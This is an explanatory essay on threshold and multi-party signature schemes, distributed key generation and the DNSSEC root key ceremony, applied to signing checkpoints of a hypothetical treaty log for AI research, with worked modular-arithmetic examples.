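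The arithmetic starts from a public value g. Raising g to a power is easy, but finding the power from the result is infeasible. Each party i has a private key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = g^xᵢ. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, use the following version to sign a message M:

1. Each signer picks a secret random number vᵢ and sends Vᵢ = g^vᵢ to a coordinator.
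2. The coordinator multiplies these values to get V, computes c = H(V ‖ M) and sends c to the signers.
3. Each signer returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the coordinator adds these up to get r.

The signature is the pair (c, r). The reader multiplies the named signers' public keys to get X and computes g^r · X^c. The terms containing private keys cancel, leaving V, so hashing the result with M must give c again. If the coordinator names a party that did not take part, X is wrong and the test fails.

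Combining public keys allows an attack that a list of separate signatures doesn't. If B waits until A has published its public key X_A, B can pick a number z and announce g^z / X_A as its own public key. The product of the two keys is then g^z, and because B knows z, B alone can sign for "A and B". Syta and colleagues prevent this by making every member prove that it knows the private key behind its public key. B can't prove this for g^z / X_A, because it would need A's private key to compute its own.

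CoSi is a signing system built for large groups of witnesses. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. If some witnesses are offline, the coordinator continues without them and records who was missing, using one bit per witness. For seven parties using Ed25519-sized keys, the signature and the record together take up about 65 bytes.

CoSi is insecure when many signings run at once. Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues showed in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* that an attacker can open several signings with an honest party and choose its own contributions after seeing that party's random values. By combining the answers, the attacker forges a valid signature on a message the honest party never approved. With 15 simultaneous signings, this takes about 2⁶² steps, which a large computing cluster can manage. With 127, it takes fewer than 2⁴⁵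 (about 35 trillion) steps.

Drijvers and colleagues offer a secure replacement that is nearly as fast. They also prove CoSi safe under two narrow conditions. Signers must handle no more than a very few requests at a time, and they must have proved that they know their private keys. An hourly log could meet both conditions, but relying on them would be a risk, and it would save only about 255 bytes per checkpoint. Syta and colleagues themselves consider a plain list practical for tens of signers, perhaps even a few hundred.

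The work on multisignatures exposed a weakness in plain lists. Micali and colleagues describe a clerk who collects signatures and acts as a "guardian angel" for a favoured signer, leaving that signer's name out unless the quorum needs it. The treaty log's operator could likewise publish only five signatures when six parties sign a false checkpoint, protecting the sixth. To prevent this, Micali and colleagues have every signer sign the list of co-signers along with the message. The signers then have to agree on the list in advance, and if one drops out, the rest must start again. That seems too burdensome for a routine checkpoint.

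### A secret record of the signers

Some governments may not want the public to know what they signed. For example, B may punish F for signing a checkpoint that B had denounced. Boneh and Komlo designed a signature for organisations in a similar position. It hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a secret tracing key identify them.

In the general construction, the signers first make an accountable signature, such as a list of separate signatures. The machine that combines their contributions encrypts this signature with the tracer's public key, attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature by enough parties, and signs the whole package. The proof reveals nothing else about the encrypted signature. A quorum cannot evade the tracer by leaving out the names, because the proof would then fail.

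A more efficient version uses Schnorr signatures. With n parties, each signature contains 3n + 9 values. At 32 bytes per value, a signature for seven parties is 960 bytes, three times the size of the plain list of five signatures.

Rival states would also have to agree on who holds the tracing key. A single tracer could protect its allies by refusing to trace. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises the design as centralised and proposes an alternative without a single tracer. Boneh and Komlo also mention splitting the tracing key among several parties.

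With only seven parties, splitting the tracing key achieves little. If five of them forge a checkpoint, only two honest parties remain, so any two shares must be enough to trace the signers. But then any two parties can also trace every ordinary checkpoint, and B needs only one other party's help to find out what F signed. The scheme could still hide the signers from journalists and the public, though a treaty could do that more simply by keeping the signature lists confidential among its members.

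### Ordinary signatures with a second secret

Porechna, of the digital-asset company EternaX Labs, proposes combining the two designs. Her paper is about companies that hold cryptocurrency for clients and want several people to approve each large transfer. Many of these companies split their signing keys, and she argues that this will become impractical with some quantum-resistant signature schemes. In her design, every member approves a transfer with an ordinary signature, and a second check uses secrets that the members hold jointly.

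The second check produces what she calls a seal. For each future transfer, the members create two random numbers, k₁ and k₂, which they split by Shamir's method so that nobody knows either one. They also publish a salted hash of each member's shares, meaning a hash of the shares together with a random string that the member keeps secret. The seal for a transfer is k₁x + k₂, where x is a number obtained by hashing the transfer's details.

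This 2-of-3 example uses remainders after division by 97. Let k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 20, and suppose the three members hold the share pairs (14, 27), (18, 34) and (22, 41). If x = 3, the first member computes 14 × 3 + 27 = 69 and the second computes 18 × 3 + 34 = 88. The line through (1, 69) and (2, 88) crosses the vertical axis at 50, which matches the correct seal, 10 × 3 + 20 = 50.

Each approving member signs and sends its result, its shares and its random string. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the shares with the published hashes, recomputes the results and works out the seal. It then marks that pair of random numbers, which Porechna calls a slot, as used, because each slot can be used for only one transfer. She estimates that 20 members could prepare 10,000 slots by sending about 12 megabytes each, which is more than the 8,760 that hourly checkpoints for a year would need.

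The main advantage claimed for Porechna's design is protection against stolen signing keys. With a plain list of signatures, a thief who has five keys can forge anything, but in Porechna's design the thief also needs the members' secrets for the slot. This protection comes more from the published hashes than from the joint calculation. The verifier has no independent value to compare the finished seal with, and the proof that outsiders can't forge an approval relies only on the signatures and the hashes. For a simple quorum, each party could apparently get the same security by publishing hashes of random one-time codes and revealing one code with each signature. Shared secrets might help with more complicated rules, such as a spending limit that nobody can read, but Porechna leaves those to separate analysis.

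The protection also ends once a member approves something in a slot, because approval reveals that member's secret. Porechna acknowledges this and recommends freezing unused slots that contain approvals from a member whose key is stolen. She regards completed slots as harmless because the verifier will never accept them again.

That reasoning works for a payment system with one shared list of used slots, but it works badly for a log whose readers are in many countries and may be offline. A thief with five old signing keys could use the secrets revealed for last year's checkpoints to sign a different history. A later reader who had not seen the original checkpoints would accept it. Preventing this would take a reliable public record of which slots the parties had already used, and a reliable public record is what the treaty log is supposed to provide.

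Porechna's claim about ordinary HSMs is only partly true. They can hold the signing keys, but the shares and the record of used slots have to be kept in other software or in a device with custom firmware. The resulting signature is also nonstandard, so every reader needs special software. To avoid this, she describes having an HSM hold a master key and sign after checking the members' approvals. A treaty that did this would again depend on a single device on some state's territory.

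A leaked key in a list stays dangerous until its owner publishes a new one. Boneh, Partap and Rotem agree in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that a plain list can't avoid this, but they built other signature schemes that identify the signers and let them replace their secrets without changing the public key. Treaty members could usually just publish a new key instead. None of these designs protects against five governments that decide to cheat, because they would legitimately hold all the necessary secrets.

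### Choosing between them, or publishing both

For human readers with updatable software, the list is the better choice. With only seven parties, the list's size doesn't matter, and rivals would want to know who signed a false checkpoint. The Tor anonymity network relied on a similarly small group when Syta and colleagues wrote. Its users accepted a directory of its servers only if a majority of nine authorities had signed it. Tools for quantum-resistant lists already exist. TrustFabric, a Google team that builds log software, has test witnesses that return separate ML-DSA-44 signatures, and the current text of *tlog checkpoint* recommends that scheme for logs in place of Ed25519.

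The joint key is better when the verifier can't change. In *Threshold Signatures for Central Bank Digital Currencies*, Abdelrahman, Rezabek and colleagues (2025) wanted to split the keys of online wallets without replacing the rest of a payment system. Their design had to produce ordinary signatures of a type that existing smart cards used, and hide from outsiders which wallets had split keys. A threshold signature met both requirements, while a list of separate signatures would have met neither.

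A treaty might use devices such as sealed monitoring equipment in data centers, or AI chips with a public key fixed at the factory. If such a device can store only one key and run one standard signature check, it cannot count separate signatures or add a new member state's key. With a joint key, the parties can change their membership without opening any of the devices.

A treaty with both kinds of reader could publish both kinds of signature. The checkpoint format already allows this, because each signature has its own line and readers skip the ones they don't recognise:

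```
treaty-log.example/ai-research
4
(R₄, written as 44 characters)

— treaty-log.example/ai-research (joint signature)
— party-a.example (A's signature)
— party-b.example (B's signature)
— party-c.example (C's signature)
— party-d.example (D's signature)
— party-e.example (E's signature)
```

With Ed25519 throughout, the signatures take up 384 bytes. The parties could also use ML-DSA-44 for the list and Ed25519 for the joint signature, for a total of 12,164 bytes. This would avoid splitting an ML-DSA key, but the fixed devices would have no protection against quantum computers.

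Under this hybrid, five conspirators could still publish a false checkpoint with a joint signature and no list, and the fixed devices would accept it. Readers who can count the separate signatures should therefore reject any checkpoint without the list, even if the joint signature is valid. An inspector who finds such a checkpoint on a device will know that something is wrong, but not who is responsible.

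Boneh and colleagues describe a structure that lets a verifier identify the signers of every message while storing only the joint public key, provided the devices can count. At the start of each period, the parties create new keys for an accountable signature, and all of them together sign the new public key with the joint key, which never signs messages. Each message then carries the accountable signature, the current public key and the joint signature on that key.

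A treaty could adapt this by using the joint key to sign a list of the seven parties' current public keys and the quorum rule. With Ed25519, the seven public keys, the joint signature and five separate signatures come to 608 bytes, plus a few more for the rule. Signing with the joint key would require all seven parties, so no coalition could sign a false list of keys if one party refused. Any party could also block a change of membership, but the existing list would remain valid and the hourly checkpoints would continue.

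## Generating the key so that no one ever holds it whole

If the treaty uses a joint key, the parties must first create it. The easiest way is to appoint a dealer, a person or machine that picks the private key, splits it and hands out the shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies how holders of key shares jointly make a Schnorr signature. It leaves key generation out of scope and describes the dealer method in an appendix only for completeness.

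According to the appendix, the parties must trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secrets confidential and delete them after handing out the shares. Rival states couldn't check any of this, because deletion leaves no evidence and weak random numbers look just like strong ones. Like the builder of Shamir's cheque-signing machine, the dealer could secretly keep a copy of the key.

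### A secret that everyone helps to choose

In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, presented in 1990, Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991) showed how to do without the dealer. They called the older schemes "autocratic" and remarked that having nobody whom everyone trusts is closer to the norm than the exception in commercial and international settings.

Joint key generation builds on a practice already used for vaults and weapons. Two controllers each enter a secret number into a lock, and the sum of the numbers becomes the combination. Neither controller knows anything about the sum without the other's number. A joint key that needs all seven parties, such as one that signs only the treaty's list of members, can work the same way. Each party picks a random number, and the private key is the sum of the seven, which nobody ever adds up.

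For a lower threshold, each party also splits its own number among the others, so that they can act without it. Here is a 2-of-3 example, using remainders after division by 11:

- Party 1 picks 3. It gives 10 to party 2 and 4 to party 3, because 10 + 4 = 14, which leaves 3.
- Party 2 picks 5. It gives 7 to party 1 and 9 to party 3.
- Party 3 picks 1. It gives 8 to party 1 and 4 to party 2.

The secret is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Parties 1 and 2 know their own numbers and can add 8 and 4 to get party 3's number. Party 1 alone lacks half of each of the other two numbers, so it can't rule out any secret from 0 to 10.

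Each party thus acts as the dealer for its own number and decides who may stand in for it. Ingemarsson and Simmons concluded that no party has to accept a greater risk of misuse than it would have accepted in a trusted dealer's scheme. They acknowledged that a party, though it cannot gain more power than the others allow, can hand out false pieces, and that the others may not notice until they try to use the secret without it. In a treaty, that might not happen until the party withdraws.

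### A polynomial from every party

Splitting numbers into sums becomes clumsy with more parties, so modern protocols use Shamir's polynomials. To share a secret s with a threshold of t, a dealer picks random numbers a₁ to aₜ₋₁ and forms

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Party i receives f(i) as its share, and the secret is f(0). Any t parties can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a known factor λᵢ and adding the results:

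s = sum of λᵢ · f(i)

λᵢ = product of j / (j − i) over the other members j of the group

With only t − 1 shares, every possible secret fits exactly one polynomial, so the shares don't favour any of them.

In distributed key generation (DKG), all the parties deal shares at the same time. In the version by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, each party picks a random number and deals shares of it to every party, including itself. Each party then adds up the shares it has received, and the total is its key share.

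The table shows a 2-of-3 example with the same three secret numbers. Shares are remainders after division by 11, and the public values in the last column are remainders after division by 23.

| Dealer | Polynomial | For party 1 | For party 2 | For party 3 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8, 4 |
| Party 2 | 5 + 4x | 9 | 2 | 6 | 9, 16 |
| Party 3 | 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2, 3 |
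| Combined | 9 + 3x | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6, 8 |

Party 2, for example, adds 7, 2 and 6 to get 15, which leaves 4 after subtracting 11. The key shares 1, 4 and 7 all lie on the line 9 + 3x, although nobody has calculated that line. To show that the shares work, parties 1 and 2 could multiply their shares by 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1, then add the results. This gives 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which is 9 after adding 11. Real parties would never do this, because whoever did the calculation would hold the whole key.

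### Checking a share without seeing the polynomial

The published values close the gap that Ingemarsson and Simmons left. They follow a method of verifiable secret sharing that Paul Feldman published in 1987. Each dealer raises a public number g to the power of each coefficient of its polynomial and publishes the results as commitments. These fix the polynomial but don't reveal it, since computing a coefficient from its commitment is infeasible at the sizes used in practice.

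In the example, g is 2. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when divided by 23, which is why the shares use remainders after division by 11. Party 1's polynomial is 3 + 2x, so it publishes 2³ = 8 and 2² = 4. Party 2 receives the value 7 from party 1 in private and checks it in two steps:

1. It raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128 and leaves 13.
2. It computes 8 · 4² from the published values, which also gives 128 and leaves 13.

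The results match, so the 7 lies on party 1's polynomial. For longer polynomials with commitments φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, party i checks that

g^f(i) = φ₀ · φ₁^i · φ₂^(i²) · …

Multiplying the parties' first commitments also produces the public key. Here 8 · 9 · 2 = 144, which leaves 6, and this matches the private key 9 because 2⁹ = 512 also leaves 6. The second commitments multiply to 8, and 6 · 8² leaves 16, which is 2⁴ and so matches party 2's key share of 4. Anyone can calculate the corresponding value for each party and later use it to check that party's contribution to a signature.

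Every party should also check that each dealer published exactly five commitments, the number a 5-of-7 key needs. If one dealer published six, the combined polynomial would be one degree higher, and signing would take six parties instead of five.

### Complaints and exclusions

Suppose party 1 sends party 2 the value 6 instead of 7. Party 2 computes 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 instead of 13, and complains publicly. If the parties sign every private message they send, party 2 can prove the fault by publishing the signed message, and anyone can repeat the check.

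A party that received nothing has no message to publish, so Pedersen-style protocols make the accused dealer publish the disputed value. If party 1 publishes 7, party 2 uses that value and both stay in the protocol. If party 1 publishes a wrong value or stays silent, the others exclude it. The other parties never learn whether party 1 sent a bad value or party 2 lied about it, but they can continue either way.

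Answering complaints reveals points on the dealer's polynomial. In a 5-of-7 scheme, a dealer that answered four complaints would expose four points, and any party with a fifth could work out the dealer's secret number. Answering five would expose the number to everyone, so the rule is to immediately exclude a dealer that faces five complaints. Five parties could abuse this rule to exclude an honest dealer, but five parties can forge checkpoints anyway.

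To exclude a dealer, the other parties leave its row out of their sums. Without party 3's row, the private key in the example would be 3 + 5 = 8, and the public key would be 3. Party 3 could still receive a key share, 9 + 6 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. *Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) makes it a design principle that the dealers, who contribute random numbers, and the recipients, who get shares, may be different groups. A state whose equipment failed during key generation could therefore still receive a share and keep its seat.

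If a party leaves before dealing out valid shares, the others exclude it in the same way. If it leaves afterwards, its number stays in the key, because the others already hold their shares of it. In the example, parties 1 and 2 could sign without party 3. In a 5-of-7 scheme, two parties could leave at this point and the other five could still sign.

Komlo and Goldberg (2020), in *FROST*, chose a stricter rule for their version of Pedersen's protocol, under which everyone stops if any check fails and investigates before trying again. Komlo and Goldberg describe this as giving up robustness, the guarantee that honest parties can finish despite cheating. They point out that robust designs are at best secure for thresholds up to half the number of parties. A 5-of-7 threshold exceeds that limit. If four of the seven parties cheat, neither they nor the three honest parties can sign. *Adaptively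 Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* describes a three-round protocol that guarantees a key, but it also assumes an honest majority.

Stopping seems right for a treaty. Nothing depends on the key before the first checkpoint, so a delay does little harm. If the others excluded B and carried on, B would have to trust a key it had not helped generate. Any party could block key generation by cheating repeatedly, but it could do the same by refusing to ratify the treaty.

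The parties would still want to know who caused a failure. According to an early draft of ChillDKG, a key generation protocol for Bitcoin wallets, the protocol usually cannot identify the culprit. An update announced by Ruffing (2024), in *BIP Draft*, added an investigation phase that can. Kampa, Escrich and colleagues (2026), in *NI-DKG*, avoid complaints by having each party attach a zero-knowledge proof to its contribution. Their protocol needs a public bulletin board that keeps time and can run computations, in practice a blockchain, which rival states would also have to agree on.

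### Making sure that everyone sees the same commitments

Feldman's check works only if all parties have the same commitments. Suppose party 1 uses the polynomial 3 + 2x with party 2 but 4 + 2x with party 3. It sends party 3 the value 10, with the commitments 16 and 4. Party 3's check succeeds because 2¹⁰ and 16 · 4³ both leave remainder 12. Party 2's check also succeeds, but party 2 computes the public key as 6, while party 3 computes it as 12. Their key shares, 4 and 8, lie on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, which corresponds to the public key 13. The two honest parties therefore could not sign together under either of the keys they computed.

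To prevent this, the protocol needs a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message from each sender. Komlo and Goldberg suggest posting the commitments on a server that everyone trusts to show all parties the same version, or adding a round in which the parties compare what they received. Rivals would prefer the comparison because it needs no trusted server.

Even with identical commitments, the parties can disagree about whether key generation succeeded. FrostDevKit's *Distributed Key Generation for FROST (BIP draft)*, the early ChillDKG text, says the result can be catastrophic. All but one participant may think the run failed and delete their secrets, while the remaining one thinks it succeeded and sends money to the new key. Nobody can ever spend that money. A treaty could make the same mistake by fixing a public key in thousands of monitoring devices after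 six of the seven parties had deleted their key shares.

Before starting ChillDKG, the participants compare an identifier that covers the list of participants and the threshold. At the end, they check that they all have the same record of the run. A participant that completes this check gets a success certificate, which it can show to others whose connection failed. Each participant must keep its secrets until it knows the outcome, however long that takes, because another may already hold a certificate. The ChillDKG draft also mentions a simpler method for organisations in different places, where they send people to one room to compare the values.

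ChillDKG's designers regard agreement as the main obstacle to using FROST. *The Key to FROST*, by Nick, Bickers and Ruffing, reviewed three FROST libraries and found that all left agreement to the user. A treaty's engineers therefore cannot assume a library that signs correctly will also generate keys safely.

### How the last party can influence the key

A subtler weakness of Pedersen's protocol is that a party can influence the public key by waiting until the others have published their commitments. In the example, party 3 sees that the key will be 6 if it stays in and 3 if it is excluded. If it prefers 3, it can provoke a complaint and refuse to answer, and the others will exclude it.

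*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2007) showed that an attacker who controls a few parties can bias the key by choosing whether a party is excluded or kept. Suppose the attacker wants a property that half of all keys have, such as a last bit of zero. One such choice gives the attacker two candidate keys, and the chance that at least one has the property is 75%. Two independent choices give four candidates, and the chance rises to about 94%.

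A party that hasn't yet committed to its own number has even more freedom to influence the public key. It could try a million numbers and keep the one that gives the key it likes best, which would let it choose about 20 bits of the key. Publishing hashes of the commitments before the commitments themselves would stop this, but it would not stop a party from getting itself excluded.

The repair by Gennaro and his co-authors settles who contributes before anyone can tell what the key will be. It works as follows:

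1. Each dealer first publishes commitments of the form gᵃ · hᵇ, where a is a coefficient, b is another random number, and nobody knows which power of g equals h. These reveal nothing about a, since every a fits some b.
2. The parties handle all complaints and exclusions using these commitments, and fix the list of contributors.
3. The contributors publish the ordinary commitments gᵃ, from which everyone calculates the public key.

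A party that dislikes the result can no longer withdraw. If it refuses to publish its ordinary commitments, the others combine their shares of its number and publish the commitments themselves, which takes five honest parties in a 5-of-7 scheme. The computing time is short. *Anchor-DKG* (Feng, Tang and Thyagarajan, 2026) puts it at 1.36 seconds per party for a group of 128.

For Schnorr signatures, Pedersen's simpler key generation protocol may be good enough. Gennaro and colleagues proved that threshold Schnorr signatures remain secure with it. The attacker can choose among several keys, but each includes an honest party's random number, which the attacker doesn't know. The proof gives a weaker guarantee, though, and Komlo and Goldberg note that Pedersen's protocol needs larger numbers to reach the same proven level of security.

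FROST accepts the bias, even though its rule of stopping after any failure lets a cheat force another attempt. It argues that sensible operators would investigate a failure instead of restarting until the cheat got a key it liked. This is even more plausible for seven governments that generate a key every few years than for computers that do it automatically. The bias would matter if the treaty also used the new public key as a source of randomness, for example to choose which data centers to inspect, but a separate lottery would avoid the problem.

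### Proving knowledge of a contribution

A party that waits to see the others' commitments can do much more damage if the parties don't have to prove that they know their own secret numbers. It could choose a first commitment that cancels out everyone else's, as can happen with the combined public keys of a multisignature, and would then know the whole private key.

Feldman's check stops this only in some cases. The cheating party doesn't know the number behind its first commitment, so it cannot calculate honest shares. But under a 5-of-7 threshold its polynomial has five coefficients, so after fixing the first commitment it can choose any four shares freely and calculate the other commitments to fit them. If three parties conspire, only the four honest parties need shares that pass the check, so three states could seize a key that is supposed to need five.

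FROST's key generation prevents this with a proof of possession, a short proof that a party knows the number behind its first commitment. It is a Schnorr signature made with that number. In the example, party 1 has the secret number 3 and has published 8:

1. It picks a random number, say 6, and computes R = 2⁶, which leaves 18.
2. It hashes its identity, a label for this session, the 8 and R. Suppose the hash is 4.
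3. It computes 6 + 3 × 4 = 18, which leaves 7 after division by 11, and publishes R and the 7.

The others check that 2⁷ and 18 · 8⁴ leave the same remainder. Both leave 13, so they accept the proof. The session label stops anyone from reusing a proof from an earlier run. If a proof fails, the protocol stops before anyone deals out shares.

### Networks that delay messages

Complaint procedures usually need deadlines, because the other parties can't tell a late answer from one that will never come. An attacker could therefore make an honest party look like a cheat by slowing its connection until it misses the deadline. Asynchronous protocols avoid deadlines and assume only that messages arrive eventually.

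The hard part is agreeing on whose contributions count. To agree without deadlines, the parties need shared random numbers, which groups usually produce with a key they have already split. *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Generation* (Das, Yurek and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for that earlier key. Each party deals out shares of a secret, waits until it has seen enough deals finish, and proposes that set of dealers. The parties then vote on each proposed set, using the secrets its members dealt to produce the random numbers for that vote.

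In tests on servers in different parts of the world, the protocol took about 3 seconds with 32 parties and the lowest threshold, and each party sent 0.7 megabytes. With 64 parties, it took 9.5 seconds and each sent 2.9 megabytes. At the highest threshold, 32 parties needed 38 to 41 seconds, depending on the type of key, and sent about 4.2 megabytes each. Das, Xiang and colleagues, in *Practical Asynchronous High-threshold Distributed Key Generation*, later cut the running time for high thresholds by 90% and the data sent by 80%.

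Newer protocols are faster still. Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Cryptosystems*, generated a key for 16 parties on several continents in 310 milliseconds. Such figures come from different machines and rest on different assumptions about cheating and delays. Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, rebuilt seven of the underlying secret-sharing protocols in one framework because published performance figures were hard to compare.

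For seven states, the difference between 310 milliseconds and 41 seconds is irrelevant, but the number of cheating parties a protocol tolerates matters. With seven parties, the 2022 protocol can tolerate two cheats and allows any threshold from three to five, so a 5-of-7 key is just within its limits. Because the protocol cannot wait for parties that may never answer, it can proceed with three contributions, which is enough if at most two parties cheat. If three conspired and also controlled the network's timing, they might supply all the contributions and know the whole key, although signing is supposed to take five.

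A treaty can avoid this risk by waiting for all seven contributions, even if that takes days. The key then includes a number from every party, so A's own contribution protects A even if A trusts none of the others. An asynchronous protocol would suit an automatic system that must replace its keys during a network attack, which the treaty doesn't need to do.

### Keys that need both A and B

The same steps can produce a key for the both-rivals rule, under which A, B and any three of the other five must sign. A picks a random number a and publishes gᵃ with a proof of possession. B does the same with b. C, D, E, F and G run a 3-of-5 key generation, which gives them shares of a third number c and the public value gᶜ. The joint public key is gᵃ · gᵇ · gᶜ, and the private key is a + b + c, which nobody calculates.

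For the one-rival rule, A and B would agree on a secret number that both keep as one piece of the key, and all seven parties would generate the other piece with a 5-of-7 threshold. RFC 9591 covers only ordinary thresholds, so either rule would need additional signing software, but the six-signature rule would not because it is an ordinary 6-of-7 threshold.

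## How the DNSSEC root key ceremony works

Key generation protocols prevent any one party from holding the whole private key, but people still have to store the devices, switch them on and convince others that they did nothing else with them. They usually do this at a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded event for making or using keys. The best-documented ceremonies protect the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses.

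DNSSEC adds signatures to the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of domain names, so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures trace back to a single root key, so anyone who misused that key could make false answers look genuine to every computer that relies on it.

### A ceremony key and an operating key

Two American organisations share the signing of the root zone, the top level of the DNS directory. Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone, signs its contents with a zone-signing key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the root key, also called the key-signing key, and uses it only to sign lists of keys. Computers accept Verisign's key because it appears on these signed lists.

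ICANN's key is a ceremony key, a rarely used key that its owner keeps offline. It certifies Verisign's operating key, a shorter-lived key used for routine signing.

A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys for the next calendar quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. It sends this key signing request to IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone. The quarter has nine slots of ten days each, with any spare days added to the last. At the ceremony, IANA's staff sign one set of keys per slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next. Verisign can then run the root zone for a quarter without anyone using the root key.

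ICANN and Verisign could each cheat without the other's help, so this division of labour isn't a threshold scheme. ICANN could certify a key of its own and use it to sign a false root zone, and Verisign could sign false entries with the key it already has. The second key is useful mainly because it lets the first stay in a safe, and because a thief who steals the second can use it only until its certification expires.

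### An afternoon in El Segundo

ICANN keeps the root key at two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Ceremony 62 took place in El Segundo on August 12, 2026. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), its main purpose was to sign the keys for the last quarter of the year, then 50 days away.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022, since revised) describes the general order of events. A signing ceremony needs at least nine people: an administrator who runs it, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, a technician and three Crypto Officers. The Crypto Officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community who don't work for ICANN or Verisign. Outside witnesses, including auditors, may also watch. Nobody may be in the ceremony room alone.

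Two safe controllers first open the two safes in a locked cage beside the ceremony room. One knows the combination of the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs, and the other knows the combination of the credentials safe, which contains a deposit box for each Crypto Officer. Nobody may serve as controller of both. Each box opens only with two metal keys, one that the Crypto Officer brings from home and one that the administrator keeps. Each box holds a smart card in a sealed, tamper-evident bag.

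The participants then set up a laptop, which is also kept in a safe. According to Verisign, the laptop's operating system is on a read-only DVD. IANA publishes a copy of the operating system and its hash so that outsiders can examine the software.

Signing then proceeds as follows:

1. Three Crypto Officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time, which activates it.
2. The administrator loads Verisign's request from a portable drive, and the software checks its contents.
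3. Somebody from Verisign whom the participants know reads out the file's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. Alternatively, the software traces the request back to the previous quarter's.
4. The HSM signs the sets of keys, and the administrator copies the results to a portable drive.
5. The administrator deactivates the HSM.

The third step matters because the HSM can't detect a substituted request. Without this step, three honest Crypto Officers could activate the device and unknowingly let it certify an attacker's key. The Crypto Officers must stay while the HSM is active. Before anyone leaves, the staff seal the cards and equipment in new bags, record the serial numbers and lock everything up again.

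Handling and checking take up most of the afternoon. According to the times in the log file names from ceremony 62, the HSM's log started at 2:12 p.m., more than an hour into the ceremony, and the four signing runs all started between 3:01 and 3:17. The participants also destroyed two old HSMs, and IANA published a certificate of their destruction.

IANA streamed the ceremony live. It later published the footage from three audit cameras, the logs from the laptop and the HSM, a log of each signing run, and two versions of the script. One version is the plan and the other includes notes made on the day, so readers can compare them. The record appeared eight days after the February ceremony, judging by the announcement *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 60 Materials* (Foley, 2026).

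Departures from the script are common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a Crypto Officer wrote that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without one. The procedure treats each departure as an incident. The administrator consults the internal witness and decides what to do, and someone records it. An outsider should therefore expect small mishaps in the record, and a record without any would be harder to believe.

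### Three cards and five shares

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (October 3, 2025) sets a threshold for each of two separate groups of volunteers. Any three of a facility's seven Crypto Officers can activate an HSM. In a disaster, any five of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders can restore the key that encrypts the backups of the root key.

| Role | What the person holds | How many | Must be independent of ICANN and Verisign |
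|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto Officer | Key to a deposit box containing a smart card | 7 at each facility | yes |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | Share of the key that encrypts the backups | 7 in total | yes |
| Safe controller | Combination of one safe | 4 at each facility | no |
| Administrator | Second key to the deposit boxes | At least 2 per facility | no |

The backups stay in the facilities' equipment safes, on smart cards or special backup HSMs. Five dishonest share holders would therefore have the decryption key but not the backups, and a burglar who took the backups couldn't read them. Share holders keep their cards in bank deposit boxes or similar places near home, and each must prove to IANA once a year that they still have their share.

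If one HSM fails, staff can restore the root key without the share holders, using a backup or another HSM at the same site. If a site loses both HSMs, five share holders can rebuild the encryption key that unlocks the backups. If every copy of the root key is lost, IANA has to create a new one and get DNSSEC validators worldwide to accept it.

The policy also requires written recovery procedures for two cases, the permanent loss of two to four of the seven shares and the permanent loss of more than four. It doesn't explain why the boundary is at four, which is an odd place for it if the only concern is restoring the key. Restoring the key takes five shares, so it is still possible after losing two but not after losing three.

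Losing five of the seven shares rather than four may matter more for secrecy than for recovery. Whoever finds five can rebuild the encryption key, while four are useless. In both cases, a working HSM still contains the key, so IANA can replace the whole set. Under the 2022 procedure, IANA generates a new encryption key, installs it in every HSM and gives new shares to all seven holders, who must attend in person. If a single holder disappears, the staff first try to get the share back. They may pass it to a successor if the seal is intact, but should treat it as compromised if somebody could have tampered with it.

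The HSM generates a new root key, and the administrator announces its hash to the witnesses. Staff then carry two encrypted copies to the other facility, and the couriers should not travel together. Under the policy, if anyone loses track of a package on the way, the key in it counts as compromised and can never be used. No new key may be used until copies are safely stored at both facilities.

### What the cards unlock

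Each HSM holds the whole root key, although the thresholds and volunteers make these arrangements resemble a split signing key. The cards unlock the HSM, and the shares protect the backups. Anyone who extracted the key from one HSM could therefore sign alone, without any cards, whereas a thief with one share of a split signing key could not.

ICANN also depends on the Crypto Officers less than the three-officer requirement implies. The officers' cards never leave ICANN's building. If an officer's metal key is unavailable, the 2022 procedure lets staff force the deposit box open, and a similar procedure covers a safe whose combination is lost. The rules call for a Crypto Officer to attend when staff force a box, but staff could physically drill it open without one. IANA's policy sets the PIN to 11223344 for every card, so the PIN would not stop them.

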